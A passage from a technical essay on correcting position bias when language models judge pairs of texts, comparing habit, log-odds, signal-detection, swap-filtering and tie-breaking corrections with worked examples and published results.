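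Frary considers "correction for guessing" a severe misnomer, because the corrected scores do not approximate what students would get without guessing. Many guesses draw on partial knowledge. A student who knows none of the answers to 15 four-choice questions, but can rule out one wrong choice on each, gets 5 right on average by guessing. The corrected score is then 1⅔ points, while without guessing it would be zero. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called the assumption that examinees either know the answer or guess at random "usually totally implausible".

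Part of this criticism does not apply to judges. Exam scorers have to assume that half of a student's guesses succeed, but a balanced design puts half of the content-based choices on the first option whatever the judge prefers, as long as the habit is the same in both orders. The all-or-nothing split is still as doubtful for a judge as for a student, because a judge may weigh position and content together in a single choice, just as a student may combine a little knowledge with a guess.

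Position bias was already a problem in exams taken by people. The *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions* lists "positional response tendencies" and partial knowledge among the factors that weaken the mathematical model. For exams taken by language models, *SCOPE* (2025) uses each model's measured position preferences to derive an inverse distribution to counter them.

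Kanzow and colleagues mention another old objection, that correcting for guessing doesn't change the students' ranking if they all answer every question. The habit correction likewise preserves the order of one judge's raw shares if the same habit share applies to them all, but it can change the order of different judges. For example, a judge with a raw share of 0.60 and no position bias appears to have a stronger preference than the judge in the running data, whose raw share is 0.58. After correction it has the weaker preference, because its share stays at 0.60 while the other judge's rises to 0.70.

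Perception researchers used the same arithmetic for people trying to detect faint signals, and they had a way to test it. The National Academies' *Detection Sensitivity and Response Bias* describes an observer who detects the signal with probability p and otherwise guesses "yes" at rate g. The observer correctly answers "yes" at rate p + (1 - p)g when there is a signal, and gives false alarms at rate g when there is none. The habit model's equation for a can be rearranged into the same form as the rate of correct "yes" answers, a = p + (1 - p)h.

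Researchers can make an observer more willing to say "yes", for example by changing the rewards, without changing how well the observer detects the signal. If the model were right, plotting correct "yes" answers against false alarms as this willingness changes would give a straight line. The measured plots are curved, and the p calculated from the formula changes with the observer's willingness to say "yes". This is one reason researchers rejected the model.

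The habit model makes the same kind of prediction if a first pick counts as "yes". The rate of "yes" is then a when the target comes first and 1 - b when the other option does. With p fixed at 0.70, the point (1 - b, a) should move along a straight line as the habit grows, from (0.30, 0.70) with no habit, through (0.72, 0.88) in the running data, to (1, 1). If a judge's rates follow a bowed curve instead, its habit-corrected share will change with the strength of its position bias, even when its preference stays the same.

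## How is a preference recovered on the log-odds scale?

In the habit model, position decides some of a judge's trials and content decides the rest. In the log-odds model, both act in every trial. Each shifts the log-odds of choosing the target by a fixed amount, and the shifts add. For the running data, with a = 0.88 and b = 0.28, the corrected share is 0.63, compared with 0.70 under the habit model.

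### Adding position to content

The log-odds of a choice with probability p, written logit p, are the logarithm of its odds, p/(1 - p). A probability of 0.50 has log-odds of 0, and the scale has no limit in either direction. A step of a given size on this scale changes the probability much more near 0.50 than near 0 or 1.

Let θ be the preference strength, which is the judge's leaning due to content, and β the position term. Then:

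logit a = θ + β

logit b = θ - β

The sign of β changes because the same pull helps the other option when the target is second. Adding the two equations removes β, and subtracting them removes θ:

θ = (logit a + logit b)/2

β = (logit a - logit b)/2

The corrected share is the probability that remains when β is zero, which is 1/(1 + e^(-θ)).

In the running data, logit 0.88 = 1.99 and logit 0.28 = -0.94. This gives θ = 0.52 and β = 1.47, and the corrected share is 0.63.

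The corrected odds are the geometric mean of the odds in the two orders, as Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) note in *DIAL*, a method for combining the verdicts of language models and people. The judge chose the target 97 times to 13 when it was first and 31 times to 79 when it was second, so the odds are 7.46 and 0.39. The square root of their product is 1.71, which gives a corrected preference rate of 1.71/2.71 = 0.63.

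The position term of 1.47 multiplies an option's odds by about 4.3 when it comes first. The judge would then pick the first of two equally good options 81% of the time, but it would still reject most bad options that come first. For example, if a text would win only 2% of the time without position bias, coming first raises its odds from 1:49 to about 1:11, so it wins 8% of the time. Under the habit model, with h = 0.60, the same text would win 61% of the time from first place.

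### The same correction with a normal curve

Perception researchers use a very similar correction, with quantiles of the normal distribution in place of log-odds. It is part of signal detection theory, which separates an observer's sensitivity, measured by d′ ("d-prime"), from any bias towards one answer.

Georgeson's course notes, *Sensitivity and Bias*, use an invented example to show why correcting for bias is necessary. Doctors detect 80% of tumours on X-ray plates and report a tumour on 20% of the healthy plates. A machine detects 98% but reports a tumour on 38% of the healthy plates. Both are right 80% of the time, yet sensitivity, d′, is 1.68 for the doctors and 2.36 for the machine. Without its bias towards "yes", the machine would be right 88% of the time. Averaging its two success rates therefore understates its ability, just as the raw share understates a biased judge's preference.

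*The Effect of Instrumental Timbre on Interval Discrimination* (Zarate, Ritson and Poeppel, 2013) shows how to code choices between two options. Listeners heard two musical intervals and chose the larger. Choosing the first interval counted as a hit if it was the larger one and as a false alarm if it was not. With the same coding, a language-model judge has a hit rate of a and a false-alarm rate of 1 - b.

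Let z(p) be the normal quantile of p, the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area below it. Georgeson gives the two-option formula as d′ = [z(hits) - z(false alarms)]/√2. Since z(1 - b) = -z(b), this becomes:

d′ = [z(a) + z(b)]/√2

The corrected share is the area under the standard normal curve below d′/√2. For d′ = 1, this is 76%, which matches the figure Lesmes and colleagues report for an observer with no bias towards either interval.

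The two divisions by √2 combine into a division by 2, so we can average z(a) and z(b) and convert the result back into a probability. In the running example, the quantiles are 1.17 and -0.58, their average is 0.30, and the corrected share is 0.62.

Published values of d′ need some care, because Zarate and colleagues leave out the √2 in their formula, which gives 0.59 instead of 0.42 for the running data. Treating 0.59 as the standard d′ would produce a corrected share of 0.66.

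### Home advantage

The log-odds model is much older than language models. Davidson and Beaver proposed it in 1977 as an extension of the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and gives every option a strength π. In that model, option i beats option j with probability π_i/(π_i + π_j). Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe two uses for the extension. A taster may prefer a sample because it comes first, and a sports team usually wins more often at home. If i comes first, or plays at home, its chance of winning becomes

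γπ_i/(γπ_i + π_j)

Here γ is the factor by which being first multiplies an option's strength. The odds are γπ_i/π_j, so their logarithm is ln(π_i/π_j) + ln γ. The first term is θ and the second is β. In the running data, the target is about 1.7 times as strong as the other option, and γ is 4.3.

### Comparing many options

The Bradley-Terry form is most useful when there are many options, such as answers from ten models. Each option has a score s, the logarithm of its strength. When i comes first, the log-odds of choosing it over j are

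s_i - s_j + β

With a single pair of options, the model has two unknowns and is fitted to two rates. It always fits perfectly, so the fit is no evidence that the model is right. With ten options, the model has ten unknowns (nine independent score differences and one position term). If every pair appears in both orders, it is fitted to 90 rates, so a poor fit can show that the model is wrong.

In some designs, scores can't be separated from position. If options A and C always come first and B and D always come second, a preference for A and C looks exactly like position bias. Showing even one pair in both orders solves this, as long as chains of comparisons link all the options. Cai and colleagues prove a more general condition, under which the position term can sometimes be estimated even if no pair appears in both orders. They also tested five order-sensitive judges with only 5% of the comparisons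 swapped. Rankings fitted without a position term became much worse at predicting human choices, while those with one remained stable.

The model is easy to fit with existing software. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (Firth, 2005) describes a package that includes an order effect, and standard logistic regression software also works (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026, *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*). For GPT-4's verdicts on the MT-Bench conversation questions, Katoch and colleagues estimated a position term of -0.165, which means GPT-4 would choose the first of two equally good answers 46% of the time. They conclude that GPT-4 favours the answer shown second, but their printed 95% interval runs from -0.253 to +0.076 and includes zero. The plus sign is probably a misprint, because -0.165 lies almost exactly midway between -0.253 and -0.076.

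One practical problem is that log-odds are infinite when a judge always or never chooses the target in one order. Butler and Whelan give procedures for finding such cases when there are many options, and Firth's package offers a bias-reduced fit. For a single pair, that fit is equivalent to adding half a trial to each of the four counts.

Estimating a bias can also make the results less accurate when the judge has none. Xu and colleagues simulated an unbiased judge and tried to identify the best options from its verdicts. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model found 86% of the best options, while a model with terms for position and other biases found 79%.

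### How averaging hides a judge's sensitivity

Researchers often average the two orders before fitting a Bradley-Terry model. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) says this "eliminates positional bias", but also proposes a position shift, which needs less computation because it does not require both orders. *Who can we trust?* (2026) warns that position bias distorts Bradley-Terry fits and, according to Liu and colleagues, averages the two orders first. In *OSCAR*, Liu and colleagues calculate how much this averaging understates a judge's responsiveness to quality.

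A judge's sensitivity is the amount its log-odds change for each unit of difference in quality. Some methods for combining judges give less weight to those with low sensitivity. But among eight judges with published sensitivities, those with a greater imbalance between first and second picks tended to have lower sensitivity, with a rank correlation of -0.98. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which almost always chose the first response, ranked 17th of 18 for sensitivity in a fit without a position term.

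The size of the effect depends on D, the net first-place preference. If the judge picks the first of two equally good options 90% of the time, D = 0.90 - 0.10 = 0.80. Suppose the target now improves by a small amount ε on the log-odds scale. A probability p then rises by about p(1 - p)ε:

- When the target is first, its chance rises from 0.90 by 0.90 × 0.10 × ε = 0.09ε.
- When it is second, its chance rises from 0.10 by 0.10 × 0.90 × ε = 0.09ε.
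- The average therefore rises from 0.50 by 0.09ε.
- Without position bias, it would rise by 0.50 × 0.50 × ε = 0.25ε.

The averaged choices show only 0.09/0.25 = 36% of the true response. In general, the two starting probabilities are (1 + D)/2 and (1 - D)/2, and p(1 - p) is (1 - D²)/4 for both. Averaging over orders therefore multiplies the slope near equal quality by

1 - D²

This factor is exact only at the point where the two options are equally good. Cai and colleagues derive one for preferences of any size. If p is the corrected share and u = 2p - 1, then

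r - 1/2 = (p - 1/2) × (1 - D²)/(1 - u²D²)

In the running example, D = 0.63 and u = 0.26, so the factor is 0.62. Multiplying the corrected deviation of 0.128 by 0.62 gives the observed 0.08. The factor is closer to 1 for stronger preferences.

Unbalanced order can lower the estimated sensitivity further. Liu and colleagues calculate an example in which a judge has a true sensitivity of 1 and a position term of 1, and the better response comes first in only 40% of comparisons. A fit without a position term estimates the sensitivity at 0.53. With balanced order, the near-equality formula gives about 0.79.

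Averaging also distorts comparisons among several options. Suppose A is better than B by 1 unit of log-odds, B is better than C by the same amount, and the judge has the position term from the running data. After averaging, A beats B 65% of the time, and B beats C equally often. From these two rates, a Bradley-Terry model predicts that A beats C 78% of the time, but the averaged share is 80%. Cai and colleagues prove that averaged shares almost never fit the model exactly, but they note that the error can be small, as it is here.

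### Testing the 1 - D² result

Liu and colleagues tested the result on 18 judges and 990 questions, each with answers from a different pair of models. They used 594 questions to estimate the models' scores and each judge's position term. On 198 other questions, they estimated each judge's sensitivity twice, with and without that term, and compared the ratio of the two estimates with 1 - D².

For 15 judges, the correlation between the logarithms of the observed and predicted ratios was 0.99. Sensitivity rose for 14 of them when the fit included position. The largest changes were for Llama-4-Scout, from 0.36 to 0.67, and gemma-3n-E4B, from 0.29 to 0.61.

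This is good evidence for moderate position bias, but the correlation makes it look stronger than it is. Nine of the 15 judges had a D between -0.3 and 0.3, so the formula predicted a loss of less than 10% for each of them. The correlation depends heavily on the two judges with the largest changes. For gemma-3n-E4B, the predicted ratio was 0.38 and the observed ratio was 0.47. A difference in this direction is expected because many pairs were not close to equal in quality.

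Liu and colleagues left out the other three judges, which had D values of 0.90 or more, because some of their estimated sensitivities were zero, which made the ratio zero or undefined. The test therefore doesn't cover the judges that need the largest correction. It also can't distinguish between the log-odds and habit models, since both sensitivity estimates assume a logistic curve.

A second test measured how well the model predicts new choices by the same judges. It used log loss, which penalises a forecast for giving a low probability to what happened. Always forecasting 50% gives a log loss of 0.693.

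| Data set | Log loss without position | Log loss with position | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-House | 0.623 | 0.482 | 23% |
| UltraFeedback | 0.609 | 0.505 | 17% |
| MT-Bench | 0.521 | 0.437 | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.615 | 0.529 | 14% |

Adding only a position term for each judge produces these large improvements, which shows that position helps predict what a judge will choose. It doesn't show that the corrected preferences are accurate, because the judge's unbiased choices are unknown.

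Human votes provide a more independent check. On MT-Bench, the fit without position ranked claude-v1 first and GPT-4 second among six models. Adding position swapped only those two, and the ranking then matched the one from 1,689 human votes. The position-adjusted scores also predicted individual human votes slightly better, reducing log loss from 0.569 to 0.560.

The correction has a larger effect on the choice of judges. On three of the four data sets, it changed which three judges had the lowest sensitivity. On UltraFeedback, it moved Mixtral-8x7B from 19th to 15th of 20, so a researcher who dropped the three least sensitive judges without correcting would have dropped Mixtral-8x7B only because of its position bias.

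### Why the habit correction is larger

Both models have a net first-place preference D between equal options. In the habit model, D is the habit share h, and the correction divides the raw share's distance from 0.50 by 1 - D. For small preferences, the log-odds correction divides the same distance by 1 - D². At D = 0.60, the running data's distance of 0.08 becomes:

- 0.08/(1 - 0.60) = 0.20 with the habit correction, for a corrected share of 0.70;
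- 0.08/(1 - 0.36) = 0.125 with the log-odds correction, for a corrected share of 0.625.

The exact log-odds figure is 0.628. It differs slightly from the approximate figure because the target and the other option are not equally good. A first-choice rate of 0.80 across these trials implies a rate of 0.81 between equal options, so D is 0.63 instead of 0.60. The preference is also large enough that the exact factor differs slightly from 1 - D².

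Since 1 - D² = (1 - D)(1 + D), the habit correction moves a small preference 1 + D times as far from 0.50. The two corrections nearly agree when the bias is weak. As the bias approaches its maximum, the habit correction becomes almost twice as large. The table applies both exact formulas to a raw share of 0.52:

| First-choice rate (f) | Log-odds correction | Habit correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.521 | 0.525 |
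| 0.70 | 0.524 | 0.533 |
| 0.80 | 0.531 | 0.550 |
| 0.90 | 0.556 | 0.600 |
| 0.95 | 0.609 | 0.700 |

The gap arises because the habit model assumes that content has no effect in some trials, while the log-odds model assumes that it has some effect in every trial. With D = 0.60, the habit model treats 60% of trials as containing no information about content, so only 40% of the preference is visible. In the log-odds model, the effect of content is weaker because the judge's probabilities are already far from 0.50, but 64% of a small preference is still visible.

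### What the log-odds model takes for granted

The first assumption is that position adds the same amount to the log-odds whichever option comes first. Suppose instead that first place adds β₁ to the target's log-odds and β₂ to the other option's. The formula for θ then returns the true preference strength plus (β₁ - β₂)/2. A judge with no preference would produce the running data if β₁ = 1.99 and β₂ = 0.94. Butler and Whelan describe an extension that gives each option separate strengths for first and second place, but with a single pair no calculation can separate such an effect from a preference.

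The results in *Fragile Preferences* suggest that the position term may also change with the quality of the options. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) addresses this kind of dependence. Even if the position term is constant, combining pairs whose preferences differ in strength can make the corrected share too small.

The second assumption is the shape of the curve that turns a preference into a probability. Suppose the judge's impression of each option is its quality plus random noise, and the judge chooses the option with the stronger impression. If the noise is normally distributed, this gives the signal detection formula. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) traces the logistic version to a 1967 result by Thompson and Singh, who used extreme-value distributions, which describe the largest of many random quantities.

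The choice of curve hardly matters for the running data, where the two curves give 0.63 and 0.62. It matters more when one of the rates is close to 0 or 1. With a = 0.99 and b = 0.10, the log-odds correction gives 0.77 and the normal one gives 0.70. Occasional slips strongly affect such extreme rates, and Lesmes and colleagues allow for them by assuming that observers answer at random in 2% of trials.

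If position bias is a habit, the log-odds correction is too small, and the error grows with the bias. For a judge that prefers the target 70% of the time when it responds to content, the correction returns 0.70 if the judge has no habit, 0.63 if its habit share is 0.60, and 0.61 if its habit share is 0.90.

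## What do verdicts that survive a swap measure?

Researchers often handle position bias without an explicit model of the judge, by showing each pair in both orders and keeping only the swap-consistent verdicts, in which the same option wins both times. In the running data, the target's share of the kept verdicts is 70% if the judge would repeat every answer exactly, and 74% if each answer is an independent draw. One can also argue for leaving the 58% uncorrected, because the judge may use position only to settle pairs on which it has no preference.

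### Three ways to score a flip

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) gives an early version of the rule. An answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and a flip counts as a tie. The paper calls this the conservative approach and describes assigning positions at random as a more aggressive one.

If a tie counts as half a win, both approaches estimate the raw share r, so the estimate for the running example stays at 0.58 and is still pulled towards 0.50. Shi and colleagues chose this score for their quality gap because it uses every pair, including pairs of similar quality that a rate based only on consistent verdicts might miss.

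Other researchers drop verdicts that flip when the order is swapped. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas from language models, ranks the models by their "order-stable" verdicts. It reports the remaining pairs separately, on the grounds that averaging the two orders would hide which comparisons the judge could not resolve. *CriterAlign* (2026), a method for judging code, applies the filter to each criterion the judge uses to compare two answers, so a pair can lose its unstable criteria and keep the rest.

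*JudgeBench* (2024) counts a flip as an error. Each of its pairs contains one correct and one incorrect response, so this is a reasonable test of ability, and a judge that always picks the first response scores zero. The rule makes less sense for preferences, where there is no reason to count every flip against the target. In the running data, it would give the target at most 28%.

How flips are counted can change a headline figure a great deal. In the 2023 paper, GPT-4 and human experts agreed on 66% of votes when flips counted as ties, and on 85% when ties were excluded. Excluding ties removed 36% of the votes and raised the agreement expected by chance from 33% to 50%.

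### What dropping the flips does to the rate

Let x be the share of pairs that flip. The target wins one of the two trials on each of those pairs, so they contribute x/2 to the raw share. If q is the target's share of the kept pairs, then r = x/2 + (1 - x)q, and therefore

q = 1/2 + (r - 1/2)/(1 - x)

This is the habit formula with the flip share x in place of the habit share h. It holds for any judge that sees each pair once in each order and must pick one of the two options. Whether q is also a good estimate of the preference depends on why the pairs flip.

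The filter also makes the first-choice rate exactly 0.50, because for every kept pair the judge picks the first option in one order and the second option in the other. A balanced rate after filtering is therefore not evidence that the filter has recovered the judge's preference.

### If the judge always gives the same answer

Suppose the running data come from 110 different pairs, and the judge would give the same answer if it saw the same prompt again. Suppose also that every flip goes to the first option. The target can then win from second place only on pairs that it wins in both orders, so those pairs make up a share b of the total. By the same reasoning, the other option wins both times on a share 1 - a. The target's share of the kept pairs is

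b/(1 - a + b) = 0.28/0.40 = 0.70

This is the same as the habit correction. The target wins 31 pairs in both orders, the other option wins 13 in both orders, and the verdict flips with the order in 66. The hand check in the habit model used the same 31 and 13 as counts of second picks.

When flips occur in both directions, the filter does better than the habit formula. The habit formula made no correction for the earlier judge whose habit favoured the first option on half the pairs and the second on the rest. The filter removes both kinds of flip and recovers that judge's true preference of 0.70, provided its answers are fixed and its habit is unrelated to its preferences.

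Real judges differ in how one-sided their flips are. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* tested three judges on pairs of similar answers, both written by GPT-3.5. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer on 75% of pairs and never the second. GPT-3.5 favoured the first on 50% and the second on about 1%. GPT-4 favoured the first on 30% and the second on 5%.

### If each answer is an independent draw

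Now suppose that all 220 trials use the same pair and the judge's answers vary at random. The researcher matches each trial in one order with a trial in the other. The target wins both with probability ab, and the other option wins both with probability (1 - a)(1 - b), so the target's share of the kept verdicts is

ab/[ab + (1 - a)(1 - b)] = 0.246/0.333 = 0.74

| | Target wins both | Other option wins both | First place wins both | Second place wins both | Kept share |
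|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers, flips only to first | 28.0% | 12.0% | 60.0% | 0% | 0.70 |
| Independent draws | 24.6% | 8.6% | 63.4% | 3.4% | 0.74 |

The raw share is 0.58 in both rows. Independent draws produce more flips, including a few towards the second position, and each extra flip makes the filter enlarge the preference further. These extra flips are chance variation, but the filter treats them as position bias.

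The log-odds model shows how large the error is. The odds among the kept verdicts are the odds in one order multiplied by the odds in the other, so their logarithm is

logit a + logit b = (θ + β) + (θ - β) = 2θ

Keeping only the verdicts that survive a swap cancels the position term β but doubles the preference strength θ. In the running example, θ = 0.52 corresponds to a share of 0.63, while the share among the kept verdicts is 0.74, which corresponds to 2θ. Halving the log-odds of 0.74 and converting back to a share gives 0.63.

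The doubling happens even without position bias. A judge that chooses the target 58% of the time in both orders gives it 66% of the verdicts that agree, because the favourite's share of double wins is larger than its share of single wins. A stricter filter makes this worse. If a researcher runs two trials in each order and keeps only unanimous results, the target gets 89% of them in the running example. The target's share of the kept verdicts therefore depends on how many agreeing answers the researcher requires, and a preference rate should not depend on that.

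Keeping only swap-consistent verdicts also inflates the differences between scores in a Bradley-Terry model. If the answers are independent draws and the log-odds model is right, this filter doubles every difference but leaves the ranking unchanged. *What Proves You Wrong* partly avoids the problem by reporting ranks, without interpreting the sizes of the scores, when one model wins nearly every stable comparison with another.

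Most judges probably fall between these two cases. Where a judge falls depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. A judge at temperature 0 nearly always repeats itself. The verdicts in *JEV versus LLMs* were close to fixed answers, since they almost never changed when the same request was repeated. But *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that repeated verdicts often changed on questions where the judge scored the two answers nearly equally when grading them separately. A judge can therefore have fixed answers on clear pairs and something like a coin toss on close ones.

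### Position as a tie-breaker

The habit model assumes that the judge has preferences on the pairs that flip, and that the habit overrides them. If the judge instead takes the first option only when it has no preference, the raw share needs no correction.

If the judge's answers are fixed, then in the running data it prefers the target on 28% of pairs, prefers the other option on 12% and is undecided on 60%. Splitting the undecided pairs evenly gives the raw share, 0.28 + 0.30 = 0.58. The 0.70 is correct for the 40% of pairs on which the judge has a preference. Reporting it as the preference rate over all pairs overstates how much the difference between the two kinds of text affects the judge's choices.

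Perception researchers have a formal version of this idea. In the indecision model of García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, an observer compares two impressions. Let D be the strength of the second impression minus the strength of the first. There are two boundaries, δ₁ and δ₂:

- if D is below δ₁, the observer judges the first stimulus stronger;
- if D is above δ₂, the observer judges the second stronger;
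- if D is in between, the observer is undecided.

If an experiment requires a choice, undecided observers have to guess, and their guesses may favour one side. Gustav Fechner, who founded this kind of research in the nineteenth century, let people say they were undecided and counted each such answer as half right and half wrong. Scoring flips as ties follows the same principle.

### Why forced choices cannot reveal indecision

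If the judge takes the first option whenever it is undecided, it picks the second only when D is above δ₂, and the lower boundary has no effect on its choices. A judge that is never undecided, but requires the second option to be better by δ₂, would make the same choices, so the choices also fit an undecided rate of 0%. The 60% figure depends on assuming that the two boundaries are equally far from zero.

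In both versions, if the impressions vary according to a normal curve, the target makes the stronger impression 62% of the time, the same as the signal detection figure from the previous section. This figure counts every slight leaning as a preference, including those too weak to get the judge past a boundary. Whether 58% or 62% is the better summary depends on whether such leanings should count.

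García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana show that this ambiguity can hide a real effect. People perceive vertical and horizontal lines of the same length as different lengths. A model that assumed no such difference fitted two observers' answers very badly when they could answer "undecided", but it fitted their answers when they had to choose, as long as it allowed for indecision. In simulations with equal numbers of trials, the three-answer format also gave more accurate estimates than forced choice.

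Research on people also shows that a lean towards one answer can come from perception as well as guessing. Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner (2019), in *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making*, asked 32 people to judge the tilt of a striped pattern, and changed the instructions to reverse which answer matched which tilt. A person who favours one answer should keep favouring it after the change, while a person whose perception is biased towards one tilt should switch answers. They found a bias in perception in 30 people and a bias towards an answer in 15. Similarly, coming first may raise a language model's assessment of a text instead of only settling a tie.

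### Do language models flip because they are indifferent?

*Utility Engineering* interprets "always pick A" as a learned way of expressing indifference when the prompt allows only "A" or "B". In its main example, GPT-4o chose between a car and a sum of money, with the options shown in both orders. It took the money both times when offered $10,000 and the car both times when offered $1,000. At $3,000, it answered "A" both times. Across many models, averaging the two orders also made the fitted utilities better at predicting choices not used in the fit.

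The car example shows that GPT-4o's choices depend on content, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o is indifferent at $3,000. In the log-odds model with little randomness, a judge picks the same position in both orders whenever its preference is weaker than its position bias. GPT-4o could therefore have a definite but modest preference for the car at $3,000 and still answer "A" both times. The improvement in prediction doesn't show indifference either, because averaging cancels much of the effect of position whatever its cause. The averaged fits were also compared with fits that did not average, not with fits that included a position term.

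Flips mostly occur where preferences are weak. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that position bias mainly affected choices between options of similar utility. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions before and after shuffling the options. More than a third of answers changed when the model's certainty was below 0.8, compared with 7% when it was at least 0.999. Both the tie-breaking account and the log-odds model predict more flips at low certainty, but the 7% of high-certainty answers that changed are hard to explain as tie-breaking.

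*Fragile Preferences* provides the most direct evidence against treating every flip as a tie. Three models chose between paint colours for a child's room, with one pair of colours at each of four quality levels. At temperature 0, each model picked the same position at least 98% of the time at every level, so a swap-consistency filter would have discarded almost all of their choices. At temperature 1, with 50 trials in each order, the models showed a statistically significant preference for one colour in eight of the 12 combinations of model and quality level.

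A constructed example in that paper explains how this can happen. One option is worth 5.1 to the model and the other 5.0, and coming first adds 0.2. Without randomness, whichever option comes first always wins. Adding random noise between -0.4 and 0.4 to the value of the option in first place makes the better option win 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second. Its raw share is then 62.5%, which reveals a preference that was invisible at temperature 0.

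The colour pairs are not typical, because Yin, Vardi and Choudhary deliberately chose colours that the model did not consistently prefer. Most of the hidden preferences may therefore be weak, and four of the 12 combinations showed none. But in three cases the flips were clearly not ties, because the result was significant at the one-in-a-million level, which requires a raw share of about 75% on 100 trials.

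### Giving the judge a way to say "equal"

If indifference causes the flips, a judge that can declare a tie should do that instead of flipping. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness or privacy, they prioritized. When the models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", they chose one of those answers in 48% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested how GPT-4o values lives in different countries, one of the subjects of *Utility Engineering*. GPT-4o valued the lives equally on a scale with a neutral midpoint, but ranked the countries when the midpoint was removed.

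These results show that forced choice can turn a neutral answer into an apparent preference. They are weaker evidence that the models have no preference, because a model may answer neutrally on a sensitive question for other reasons, and answering "Depends" does not mean that it rates the two options equally.

Mahajan and colleagues also tested whether the remaining answers were more informative. They compared each model's ranking of values with the ranking implied by its forced choices in moral dilemmas. Excluding neutral answers from the abstract comparisons raised the rank correlation for LLaMA-3.1-405B from about 0.2 to 0.7, which supports the filter's premise that discarding weak comparisons gives a better ranking. But when the models could also answer neutrally in the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below, because few decisive choices remained.

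A tie option doesn't always stop the flips, however. In the 2023 test on similar answers, the standard prompt allowed ties, and the judges always declared one when the two answers were identical. But GPT-4 changed its verdict on 35% of the similar pairs when the order was swapped. Position seems to have changed the judgment in at least some of those cases, although a judge might also be reluctant to declare a tie unless the texts are the same.

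### Dropping the flips from the AI-AI bias data

In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed Laurito and colleagues' public data on choices between human and model-written texts. He tested whether models prefer their own writing to that of other models, and found no detectable sign that they do. Żatuchin discloses that the question bears on the business of his company, which measures how AI systems describe brands.

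The data include how often the judge chose the first text in each of 27 runs, each with one judge and one model's texts. Żatuchin sorted the pairs in these runs by whether the winner in both orders was the model-written text, the human text, whichever text came first or whichever came second. He counted pairs in the last two groups as decided by position.

The first-choice rate ranged from 0.109, for GPT-3.5 judging GPT-4's film summaries, to 0.923, for Llama-3.1-70B judging Mixtral's product descriptions. Another run of the GPT-3.5 comparison gave a very different rate. These extremes are not visible in the original study's averages for each judge.

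Across the 27 runs, position decided between 8% and 84% of pairs, with a median of 40%. At the median, dropping these pairs puts the preference rate 1.67 times as far from 0.50 as keeping them does. Dropping them changed the share of model-written choices by 0.145 on average and by 0.424 at most.

Llama's judgments of its own product descriptions show how much can depend on this step. Llama chose its own text over the human one in 63% of trials, about 20 percentage points less often than it chose the other models' texts. This looks like a dislike of its own writing. But position decided 72% of these pairs, compared with 26% for the other models' texts. The formula for the kept share gives

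q = 0.50 + 0.13/0.28 = 0.96

For the other texts, the same calculation gives about 0.94, so the apparent dislike disappears. Because position decided 72% of pairs, the raw share could not have exceeded 0.64, and it was 0.63. Żatuchin writes that position pulled Llama's share down "from 0.83 to 0.63", but 0.83 appears to be its average raw share for the other models' texts.

The 0.96 figure comes from about 30 of the 109 products. If Llama's position bias is a habit that overrides its preferences, 0.96 is a reasonable estimate for the rest too. If position only breaks ties, Llama preferred its own text on about 27% of products and the human text on about 1%, and had no preference on the other 72%. The log-odds model gives about 0.86 if all the flips favored the first text, but *a* would then be 0.99, so close to 1 that rounding alone could move the result by several points.

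Żatuchin recommends that future studies record the position chosen in every trial and model the pull towards 0.50 rather than remove the pairs that position decided. One reason to prefer modelling is that the filter selects different pairs for different judges. It would keep 28% of the pairs with Llama's own texts and 74% of those with other models' texts, and the pairs that survive heavy position bias are likely to be the ones with the clearest differences. Two kept shares may therefore differ because they are calculated from different products, even if the judge's preferences are the same.

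## How can one tell which correction suits a judge?

The running data support five different preference rates, depending on how position and content combine in the judge's choices:

| Reading of the data | Fitted quantities | Preference rate |
|---|---|---|
| Position only settles ties, so the raw share stands | undecided on 60% of pairs | 0.58 |
| Position and content add up on a normal curve | preference 0.30, position 0.88 | 0.62 |
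| Position and content add up in log-odds | θ = 0.52, β = 1.47 | 0.63 |
| Position is a habit in some trials | h = 0.60, p = 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Only swap-consistent verdicts count, with independent draws | none beyond a and b | 0.74 |

The 220 choices behind the table cannot show which reading is right, but other kinds of trial can. The existing evidence counts against a habit of constant strength. However, no study appears to have fitted the habit and log-odds models to the same language-model choices and compared their predictions.

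### Why two rates cannot decide

All four models can reproduce any rates a and b between 0 and 1 with a larger than b. The habit model does so with h = a - b and p = b/(1 - a + b), which both lie between 0 and 1. In the log-odds model, suitable values of θ and β always exist because every probability between 0 and 1 has finite log-odds. The same argument applies to the normal curve. The tie-breaking model reproduces the rates with an undecided share of a - b and a share b of pairs on which the judge prefers the target.

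Each account has two free quantities and fits two rates exactly, so all of them make the observed counts equally likely. With 110,000 trials per order instead of 110, a researcher would know a and b very precisely but still have no reason to prefer one account. To tell the accounts apart, the researcher has to measure a new rate without adding a new unknown, by holding h or β fixed while something else changes.

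The 0.74 drops out, because the swap filter exaggerates the preference when answers are independent draws. That leaves three serious candidates, 0.58, 0.63 and 0.70, with 0.62 as a close relative of 0.63. They make these predictions:

| Test | Habit (h = 0.60) | Log-odds (β = 1.47) | Tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| a - b when the target is far better (θ = 3) | 0.60 | 0.17 | about 0 |
| First-choice rate on identical options | 0.80 | 0.81 | about 1 |
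| Raw share under a prompt that removes the bias | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
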